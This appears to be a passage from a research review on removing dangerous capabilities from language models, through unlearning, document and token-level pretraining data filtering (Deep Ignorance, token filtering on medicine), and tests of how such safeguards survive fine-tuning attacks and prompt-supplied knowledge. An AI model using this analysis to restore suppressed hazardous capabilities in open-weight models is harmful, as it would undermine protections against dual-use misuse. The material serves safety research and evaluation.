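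The paper shows these losses only in plots. They range from roughly 1.4 to 2.2 per token, so the largest gap between any two models is about 0.8, or a factor of 2.2 in the typical probability of the correct token. The effect of early exposure must be smaller than that, because the range also covers three sizes of music dataset and the losses before and after fine-tuning. A developer who tested the model only at the end of the second stage would still miss this effect because, as in the Korean experiment, models with nearly the same outputs responded differently to further training.

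The models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total, which might have explained the result. In a second experiment, every model trained on each music token exactly once, either in pretraining or in the second stage. Moving tokens into pretraining made the music loss higher immediately after the second stage but lower after the chemistry fine-tuning, so the timing of exposure matters as well as the quantity.

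Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. This is hard to reconcile with their report that retained performance improved consistently as more of the music moved into pretraining. If it kept improving until all the music was in pretraining, a developer who cared only about retention would skip the second stage, and a compromise would suit only someone who also wanted good performance before any fine-tuning. The best split for immediate performance isn't settled either. It was usually half and half in the progress report, but in the later paper it was all the music in the second stage.

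### Larger models and other ways to retain a capability

Both experiments used a single learning rate for the final fine-tuning. The team also tried many settings for the second and third stages and compared the best trade-offs between keeping the old capability and learning the new one. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the trade-off in all four sequences. At one billion parameters, with 20 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure helped again for music but made no noticeable difference for instruction following learned from FLAN. It did help with a newer instruction dataset, Tulu 3.

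The researchers also tested two changes to the second stage. *Replay* adds a little general web text to the specialised data. *Dropout* switches off random units during training so that the model can't depend too heavily on any of them. In the small models, both improved retention beyond what early exposure achieved. In the larger ones, replay alone hardly changed the main trade-off. Dropout still helped, but at many settings it made the model worse at predicting general web text. Using early exposure, replay and dropout together retained the target capability best.

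Two other studies found that choices made before fine-tuning affect forgetting. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, models that went through midtraining forgot less than models that continued pretraining on specialised data alone. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the training method instead of the data, to find parameters where small changes raise the loss only a little. A one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model given a short midtraining phase with this method forgot 31 per cent less when later trained on mathematics.

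### Why early exposure might help

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network that learns three tasks in turn. The network can learn the second task by adjusting *shared* directions, which the other tasks also use, or *specialised* directions, which only the second task uses. It learns the strongest directions first and leaves the weakest near zero.

Without early exposure, the specialised directions aren't used in pretraining and stay at zero. A direction that starts the second stage at exactly zero can't grow, so the network has to adjust the shared directions instead, and the third task then changes them again. With early exposure, a fraction α of the pretraining examples come from the second task. A specialised direction of strength β then has an effective strength of αβ, which may be enough for the network to learn it. The third task doesn't use that direction,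 so its gradient there is zero and the knowledge survives.

The formal proof of this doesn't work as written. It requires the specialised directions to be stronger in the mixture than the shared directions they compete with:

$$\alpha\beta > (1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,s_{\text{post}}$$

Here s<sub>pre</sub> and s<sub>post</sub> are the strengths of a shared direction in the first and second tasks. The proof also assumes that s<sub>post</sub> exceeds s<sub>pre</sub> by more than 2β. Since strengths can't be negative, the right-hand side is greater than 2αβ for any positive α, and the inequality never holds. The general idea may still be correct. Feng (2026) calls the theory a "mechanistic illustration" and not a proof about modern language models in *Learning to Remember*, a thesis on the same work. But for now, the theory doesn't explain why a dose of 3 per cent is enough.

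The researchers also looked for the effect in OLMo-2 7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much the loss rose on 50,000 examples from its instruction data. On examples that the model could predict easily even before instruction tuning, the loss rose about a quarter as much as on unfamiliar examples that the instruction-tuned version had predicted equally well. This result fits the theory but doesn't show that exposure was the cause, since an example can also be easy to predict because it is simple or formulaic, even if the model hasn't often seen anything like it.

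### From accidental forgetting to deliberate unlearning

All these experiments measure *accidental forgetting*, a side effect of training on something else, whereas *deliberate unlearning* targets the capability itself. If early exposure protects a capability against both, a small amount of unwanted text in pretraining, such as hazardous documents that a filter missed, would make the capability it teaches harder to remove later.

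The proposed mechanism doesn't imply that the capability would also resist unlearning. A direction specialised for music survives fine-tuning on chemistry because chemistry text never uses it. A forget set about music would use it, so the gradient along it would no longer be zero. The direction might even be easy to remove because it serves nothing else, just as Ghosal and colleagues could remove memorised random strings with less damage than memorised stories. Feng's thesis leaves open what happens when later training data conflicts with the capability, and unlearning is an extreme case of this.

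If a model learned something only in the second stage, the developer can go back to the checkpoint saved before that stage and repeat the later training without the unwanted data. The developer can't do this if the data was mixed into pretraining from the beginning, because no clean checkpoint exists. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* uses the same contrast in a proof. Fine-tuned knowledge can be removed without losing other knowledge by restoring the old parameters, but under the paper's assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always removes some other knowledge too.

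Unlearning experiments have also found a large difference, though other factors may have contributed to it. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text. Unlearning invented people, whom they had added by fine-tuning, lowered the model's score on a general test by at most about 10 per cent, while unlearning celebrities learned in pretraining lowered it by more than 90 per cent. However, a celebrity is connected to far more of what a model has learned than an invented person is. The paper also specifies LoRA only for the experiments on invented people, so the unlearning procedure may have differed too.

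The DUET results avoid the first problem because they cover the same real facts before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copy resembles Feng's models with early exposure, since it was trained on the facts in pretraining and again in fine-tuning. With NPO, popular facts were easier to unlearn from this copy than less popular ones, whereas they should have been harder if more early exposure made unlearning harder. This is evidence that findings about accidental forgetting don't carry over directly to unlearning, although popularity is only a stand-in for exposure and the use of LoRA may have affected the result.

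### When the order of training matters for unlearning

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of training affects deliberate unlearning in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They put five Llama and Qwen models through the same four stages of fine-tuning but moved one stage, a set of polite refusals, to first, second, third or last place. They then made the models unlearn the refusals. In two of the Llama models, versions that had made almost identical predictions before unlearning soon diverged. A model's training history can therefore affect deliberate unlearning even when it isn't visible in the model's scores, much as Feng and colleagues found for accidental forgetting.

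But in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were slowest to unlearn when the model had learned them last, the opposite of what the work on early exposure would suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the refusals' average log-probability by 14.9 when they had been learned first and by 2.9 when they had been learned last. Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect. It doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues, who exposed some models to the data early as well as late. Each of Yu's models learned the refusals in only one stage, and when that stage came early, the later stages may have weakened the refusals before unlearning began.

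A study of much smaller networks suggests that early mixing could make a capability harder to suppress without side effects. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout training, while others started with data that was 90 per cent one task and moved gradually to an equal mix.

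The networks with the uneven start used largely separate components for the two tasks. Disabling the attention block in their second layer reduced accuracy at copying the first symbol to 2 per cent, while accuracy at copying the last stayed at 99 per cent. In the networks with the equal mix, both tasks depended on that block. Fine-tuning these networks to refuse one task caused many mistaken refusals of the other, whereas the networks with the uneven start made few such mistakes.

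If this carried over to language models, a capability held back until late in training would be easier to suppress cleanly than one mixed in throughout. Feng's theory implies the opposite, since it holds that early mixing causes separate directions to form. Only 22 of the 100 toy networks trained on the equal mix learned both tasks well enough for comparison, so the toy result comes from a selected group. The researchers also measured only suppression and did not test whether the refused task would come back.

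### An experiment that would settle it

Feng and colleagues did not test unlearning, but their design would suit a direct test. An experimenter could take two models that predict music equally well after the second stage, one with early exposure to music and one without, and unlearn music in both with the same method, using general web text as the retain set. The experimenter would count the unlearning steps each model needs to reach a given music loss, measure the damage to other text, and then run the relearning test, with an oracle that never trained on music as the baseline.

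If early exposure also protects against deliberate unlearning, removing music from the exposed model should take more steps or do more damage to the model, and music should come back sooner. Removal should instead take fewer steps or do less damage if specialised directions are easy to target. Comparing models trained on each music token only once, but at different stages, would show whether any difference came from timing or from the total amount of music.

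One of those models would be trained on all its music during pretraining, with no second stage. It is the closest match to the practical problem, because developers rarely give a model extra training on knowledge they want it to lose.

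## Filtering documents on dual-use biology: the Deep Ignorance models

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. In *data filtering*, the developer instead leaves the relevant text out of the corpus before pretraining, which produces something close to an oracle. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters, far larger than Lee and colleagues' oracles, on 550 billion tokens each. They published these models alongside an unfiltered version as the Deep Ignorance suite.

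Deep Ignorance is about dual-use biology, which is useful in medicine but could also help someone build a weapon. The texts and test questions cover related but fairly harmless knowledge, so the team could publish most of its methods and results.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

The pretraining corpus held about 410 million web documents. Running a large language model over all of them would have taken too much compute, so the team began with a keyword search. To build the keyword list, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant. They then had Llama assess each term separately, and kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences came from the labelled papers rather than from general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, many of them ordinary medical vocabulary,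 such as "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine".

About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contained fewer than two listed terms, so they stayed in the corpus without further checks.

The full version of the filter passed the remaining documents to a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned to tell the labelled papers from general biology and ordinary web text. Relevant knowledge on the web doesn't always look like a scientific paper, so they also trained the classifier on papers that Llama had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and on about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. The filter removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1 per cent chance of being relevant. The team chose this low threshold because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping relevant ones.

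Using both stages on the whole corpus added 0.83 per cent to the compute for training one model. Preparing the filter used about 70 per cent of that extra compute, mostly to generate examples with Llama. Preparation would take the same amount of compute for a larger corpus.

### The strong and weak filters

The *strong filter* removes every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents. The *weak filter* handles pretraining documents the same way but sends flagged midtraining documents to the classifier, which removed 4.96 per cent of the midtraining set. The team replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. The two filters therefore differ only in the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens.

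Both filters remove a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set that included web documents, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. A random sample of what the weak filter removed includes a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19 and a news story about oil prices. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rates on the training corpus itself, which would have required labelling a large number of documents.

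All the models had the same design and training settings. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Differences between the models should therefore come from the data or from chance variation between runs.

### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. But always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, probably because question writers qualify the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones. A model could learn this strategy from multiple-choice exams on other subjects, without knowing any virology.

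O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the test. For the first, they showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. All three chose the right option for 405 questions, so the team dropped those and kept the other 868. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored 73 per cent on the dropped questions and 43 per cent on the rest, which suggests that the original test considerably overstates what models know.

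The second version, a *cloze* test, hides the options from the model altogether. The tester gives the model the question q, computes the probability of each possible answer a separately, and scores it as

$$s(a) = \frac{\log p(a \mid q)}{|a|}$$

where |a| is the length of the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division, long answers would usually lose, since each extra token lowers the total probability. The team left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

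### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

The team compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, the post-training method that had been most resistant to tampering in an earlier benchmark. Like RMU, it changes the model's internal activations on forget-set text and preserves them on retain-set text. It pushes the forget-set activations to be at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers can no longer use the information they relied on. The team used LoRA at several layers. A second version adds *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs the activations during training to try to bring back the unwanted answers, so that the model learns to withhold them despite the disturbance.

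The table shows percentage scores before any fine-tuning, from the model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the project. The last column averages scores on MMLU, PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

| Model | WMDP-Bio, corrected multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
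|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 56.5 |

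Both main filters lowered the model's score on the cloze test to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing. Those extra points could come from relevant biology that the filters missed, general biology that helps with some questions, or test-taking habits that the correction didn't catch.

The filters might have removed exam-style text, leaving the filtered models with less practice at multiple choice. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed the same, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

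The choice between the strong and weak filters made little difference. With 868 questions, the sampling error on each score is about 1.6 points, so the strong filter's slightly worse multiple-choice result is not meaningful. The extra-weak filter used both stages throughout, with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5. It removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the strong filter, but still achieved around 60 per cent of the strong filter's effect on both tests. Much of the tested knowledge must therefore come from a small number of plainly relevant documents, and the rest from a much larger number in which it is harder to spot.

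The weak filter did not visibly reduce performance on the general benchmarks, and the strong filter may have reduced it slightly. Averaged over the three benchmarks other than LAMBADA, the unfiltered model scored 59.0, the weakly filtered model 59.2 and the strongly filtered model 58.3. With LAMBADA included, the weak filter appears to have improved performance, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, which was erratic in these experiments. The unfiltered model's own LAMBADA score fell from 63 to 47 per cent during midtraining.

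By the cloze measure, the unfiltered model learned the tested biology from ordinary web pages in pretraining. Its checkpoint from before midtraining scored 36.1 per cent on the cloze test, almost the same as the final model, even though scientific papers made up 23 per cent of the midtraining text. Its multiple-choice score rose from 38.3 to 43.0 per cent during midtraining, perhaps because that stage also included many exam-style instructions. The suite has no model with filtering in only one of the two stages, which would have tested directly when the model learned the biology.

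Circuit breaking beat filtering on multiple-choice questions and roughly matched it on the cloze test. Developers can also apply it to a finished model, whereas each filtered model took about five days to train on 128 GPUs. These scores alone would give a developer little reason to filter.

### Relearning from 300 million tokens

The two methods performed differently on the relearning test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The test is demanding because experts drew the WMDP-Bio questions from papers in this set.

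The paper shows the results only as curves, without final scores. O'Brien and colleagues write in a blog post that all the models improved. Circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning, but the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end of fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* defines a model as tamper-resistant if it stays below the unfiltered baseline after fine-tuning. This standard is looser than matching an oracle, since a model could regain much of the missing knowledge and still meet it. But it suits this experiment because the filtered models are themselves the closest thing to an oracle.

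Unlike in Deeb and Roger's test, the fine-tuning text contained many of the answers, so even a model trained on perfectly filtered data would have learned some of them. The filtered models' improvement therefore doesn't show that the filters missed anything. The comparison with circuit breaking is more informative because the circuit-broken models were fine-tuned on the same papers and started with similar or lower multiple-choice scores. Their much faster recovery suggests that circuit breaking had left knowledge in place.

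For the version of the paper published in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on some of the text that the filter had removed, the 80,000 midtraining documents that the classifier had rated most relevant. At 150 million tokens, these documents raised the scores less than the WMDP papers did, especially on the cloze test. This supports the team's view that the main test was hard. It may also reflect the benchmark, since training on the papers behind the questions gives a model an advantage that broader training in the subject wouldn't.

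Adding synthetic documents with deliberately false biology to midtraining brought no clear improvement over filtering alone.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a milder test, fine-tuning the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The circuit-broken models quickly regained the biology they had seemed to lose, which is the clearest evidence that circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change.

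If the Wikipedia articles had contained the answers, the filtered models should have learned them too. Unlike the filtered models, the circuit-broken models must therefore have had the answers in their parameters all along, and general training was enough to undo the changes that had hidden them.

A filtered model is therefore a safer starting point than a circuit-broken one for a customer who wants to adapt a published model for a harmless purpose.

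### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that didn't learn a fact in pretraining can still use it if it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

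Circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations for text on the subject, whether the model learned it in training or is given it in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking added did badly even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone. But no defence or combination of defences worked when the testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

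A filtered model can still use dual-use information supplied in its prompt, which can be an advantage for a company that keeps the model's weights private. The company could train one filtered model and give only trusted customers, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of dual-use papers. A developer who publishes the weights can't control what people put in the prompt.

Deep Ignorance played down this risk in a footnote, arguing that someone with a search tool could read the same text without a model. Kyle O'Brien, its first author, has since rejected that argument. O'Brien (2026) says it was based too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025, and points out that AI agents now greatly help even people who already have the relevant skills. A model that can find, read and apply a paper may help someone who could read the paper but not apply it alone.

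### Whether 300 million tokens is a lot

The fine-tuning took little compute, using about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost.

Deep Ignorance argues that good data will be the harder thing to obtain. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and the paper says that text on truly dangerous subjects might require rarer expertise than these harmless stand-ins. This is reasonable, but the figure is weak support because it includes the cost of writing test questions and covers subjects besides biology. The biology papers also came from PubMed, a public database. The paper adds that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

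None of the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list fine-tuned for more than 3,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in this test. In their blog post, they claim *resistance*, not robustness. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little of it.

It is uncertain how far the result extends to stronger models. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio, so it had less relevant knowledge to lose than most models of its size. The unfiltered model scored 43 per cent on the corrected multiple-choice questions, compared with 58 for OLMo-2 7B and 65 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Modern training runs are also longer. Olmo 3's pretraining was about twelve times as long as that of the Deep Ignorance models, so a filter that missed the same share of relevant text would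 let through about twelve times as much of it.

The experiments cover only one subject and use models without instruction tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as toxicity.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Later tests also showed that unlearning applied to a finished model is fragile. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned publicly available unlearned models on four fifths of the WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on the rest. Some methods slowed relearning under certain settings, but none prevented it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found, using medical text, that filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than models unlearned with RMU, by a margin that grew with model size.

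The *DETER* models resisted retraining even more than the filtered Deep Ignorance models. Filtering can give much less protection in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models trained on protein sequences rather than prose, fine-tuning reversed the effects of filtering with relatively little compute.

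Evidence from the large AI companies is mixed. According to O'Brien, Anthropic used a different method and reached conclusions similar to those in the Deep Ignorance paper, but OpenAI reported negative results that are hard to reconcile with those conclusions. O'Brien wants more filtering research that outsiders can inspect in full.

O'Brien has also become more pessimistic about what filtering can do for published models, and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". The experimental results haven't changed, but O'Brien now gives more weight to the two known weaknesses, fine-tuning on relevant text and supplying that text in the prompt. O'Brien considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable. Commenters on O'Brien's posts suggest one possible reason, that a good enough reasoner might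 work out the missing knowledge from the general chemistry and biology that a filter leaves in. The Deep Ignorance models are a poor test of this because they have only 6.9 billion parameters and have to answer immediately.

Other researchers have begun to use the public models to study which parts of a document teach a model the unwanted knowledge. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, includes a case study on the strongly filtered model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP papers, and ranked each token by how much it contributed to the model's performance on the corrected WMDP-Bio questions. When they repeated the training without the top tenth of the tokens, the loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random tenth. Much of the text in even a plainly relevant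 paper may therefore teach the model little of this knowledge, but a document filter removes the whole paper.

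## Filtering single tokens on medicine

A filter that works on single tokens could remove the medical parts of a paper and keep the rest. It could also catch a medical sentence in a document about something else. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford built such a filter and tested it on medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

Their motive came partly from GPT-2, an early language model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The GPT-2 team had filtered non-English pages out of the training corpus, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, including phrases quoted inside English documents, and GPT-2 learned some basic French from it. A document filter must either keep such phrases or discard the English around them.

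Medicine is scattered in a similar way through FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used. By their token classifier's count, 37 per cent of documents are more than a tenth medical, 40 per cent are a tenth or less medical, and 23 per cent contain no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. The token counts probably overstate how widely medicine is scattered, since a classifier that wrongly flags one token in a thousand will flag something in most long documents, even those that contain no medicine.

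### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a token. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. With m<sub>t</sub> = 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, the loss on a document is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} (1 - m_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

*Removal* uses the same loss but also replaces every medical token in the text with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

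Suppose a travel article says that a tourist caught malaria and flew home early. Under loss masking, the model is not trained to predict the word "malaria", but it still reads the word while learning to predict "flew home early", and could learn that malaria can cut a trip short. Under removal, it reads only that the tourist caught something and flew home early. Removal hides the medical content completely, but it leaves gaps in text that masking would keep coherent.

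### How the labels are made

Labelled documents are fairly easy to obtain, but nobody had a large collection of web text with each medical token marked. Rathi and Radford made one with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. The researchers took about 16,000 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B and had one Claude model describe each feature and another pick out the medical ones. After they dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

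A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features respond to it at four standard deviations or more above their average. Requiring two features guards against feature descriptions that are wrong or too broad. The label then spreads, token by token, to neighbours on which at least one medical feature is active, so the method can label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

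Running Gemma over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier combines the activations of two language models with 224 million parameters each, one processing text left to right and the other right to left. Both directions matter because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program, and the words that show which one is meant may come later. By the usual rule of thumb, running this classifier takes less than a tenth of the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the same text, and the share shrinks for larger models.

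On web documents, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, with recall, the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags. ModernBERT-Large, the model behind the Deep Ignorance classifier, scored 0.812 on the same task. These scores measure agreement with the sparse autoencoder's labels, which contain errors. Still, when Rathi and Radford filtered the same share of tokens with several classifiers, the ones with higher scores filtered better.

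### What the filtered models know

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with no filtering, with document filtering, and with each kind of token filtering. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the field closest to it. At 521 million parameters, they varied the share of filtered text from 3 to 50 per cent. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology text than the document-filtered ones.

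The largest models were tested on medical exams after being trained to answer multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian entrance exams and the American licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the licensing questions and on the medical part of MMLU. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other subjects. Even without filtering, a model of this size learns little medicine, and the smaller unfiltered models were too weak for these exams to be informative.

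Token filtering made answers to common health questions much worse. A Claude model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, or as little as a twentieth according to another passage in the paper. Document filtering had a milder effect. In the published examples, an answer from the model trained with loss masking gives bullying and peer pressure as causes of botulism. An answer from the model trained with removal, on how to tell a cold from Covid, describes a cold as "a lack of heat".

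### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine in their largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. To calculate this, they measured the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If the filtered model used compute C<sub>f</sub> and the matching unfiltered model would need C<sub>b</sub>, then

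$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$$

So an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute would predict medical text equally well. Training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with removal therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model does about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

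The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. As compute grew, the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text, but more slowly than unfiltered models.

The figure of 7,000 is rough, though. The smallest unfiltered model in the series used about a 900th of the largest one's compute, so the estimate seems to depend on extrapolating to even smaller models. The measure also favours token filtering. The researchers used their sparse-autoencoder method to restrict the medical test text to medical tokens, which the token-filtered models were barely trained to predict. Such a model might give "catheter" a very low probability even in a sentence it otherwise handles well. Multiple-choice exams largely avoid this problem because the model only has to pick a letter, and on the exams token filtering had a much smaller advantage.

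Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting loss masking 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective by the same measure. In Hubble, by contrast, memorization of passages inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. General medical knowledge seems to last longer than memorized passages, perhaps because the model keeps using it to predict later text.

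### Relearning from medical papers

For the relearning test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on medical text matched the unfiltered model's. They compared filtering with RMU, the activation-scrambling method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed more text than the RMU model by these factors:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens to match the unfiltered model, relative to RMU |
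|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

The RMU model began with by far the highest loss on medical text, about three times that of the model trained with removal, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps. The filtered models improved more gradually.

Token removal therefore needed almost nine times as many tokens as document filtering. *DETER* repeated this comparison in a similar setup and found a much smaller difference. Token removal needed 1.3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters and 2.2 times as many at one billion. Model size may partly explain the discrepancy, since the largest *DETER* models are only a little over half the size of Rathi and Radford's. The *DETER* document filter was also stricter. Its threshold let through only about 1 per cent of medical documents in a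 test sample, whereas Rathi and Radford chose thresholds that balanced precision against recall. That choice may also help explain why document filtering did less well in their study than in *Deep Ignorance*.

In *DETER*, the billion-parameter filtered models needed very little training data to match the unfiltered model's loss. The document-filtered model took about 100,000 tokens, or two or three training steps, and the token-filtered model took 230,000, or five or six steps. The ratio between such small numbers is weak evidence of how well a filter would resist someone with a large dataset.

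However, a model can match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text without recovering the missing medical knowledge. *DETER* also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, this loss was 2.64 higher for the 521-million-parameter model trained with token removal than for the unfiltered model. It was still 2.34 higher by the time the filtered model had caught up on PubMed text. The first few steps of fine-tuning had apparently taught the model the vocabulary and style of medical papers, but hardly any of the facts needed to answer the questions. If so, the token counts in both studies greatly understate how much training it takes to restore useful medical knowledge.

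### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

Developers usually want a model to refuse dangerous requests and to lack the knowledge to fulfil them. Filtering might make refusal harder to train, because a model that was never trained on a subject may be bad at recognising it. To test this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried them on new examples of both.

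The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The researchers suggest that a token-filtered model can solve this task by separating words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. That would be easier than recognising toxic text, which is mostly made of familiar words. This difference could explain why earlier studies found that removing toxic text made models harder to control.

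Their explanation implies that a token-filtered model should be poor at telling one unfamiliar subject from another. To check, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. The classifiers for token-filtered models separated medical from non-medical text about as well as those for the unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

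The document-filtered model's over-refusal may depend on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal still refused the most health questions.

All the ordinary requests were non-medical, so this experiment doesn't test the harder task of refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones on a closely related subject. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) studied this task in *Mark, Don't Erase* with a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it to refuse hazardous biology questions unless a special marker was present, which users of the deployed model would never have, and varied how many of the answers in the training data were correct. The more the model still knew about the hazardous subject, the better it distinguished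 hazardous questions from ordinary virology questions (a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs).

The two results are compatible. A model can refuse a whole subject because all the vocabulary is unfamiliar, but it needs some knowledge of the subject to refuse only part of it. Lee, Han and Yun's method assumes that the developer keeps the weights private, since the hazardous knowledge stays in the model.

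### Wrong labels

Since GPT-2 learned some French from scraps, a token filter that misses some medical text might leave enough to learn from. Rathi and Radford tested this by flipping a random share r of their classifier's labels. If the classifier is right with probability a, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

When label accuracy is a = 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. In models of up to 521 million parameters, even a small increase in errors made filtering considerably less effective. Further errors did less harm once the labels were poor.

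Real classifiers also make systematic errors. A classifier trained mainly on formal papers might miss every patient forum, and the model could then learn a coherent body of medicine from the forums. Randomly flipping labels spreads the same number of missed tokens thinly over all kinds of text, so the experiment may understate the harm from systematic errors.

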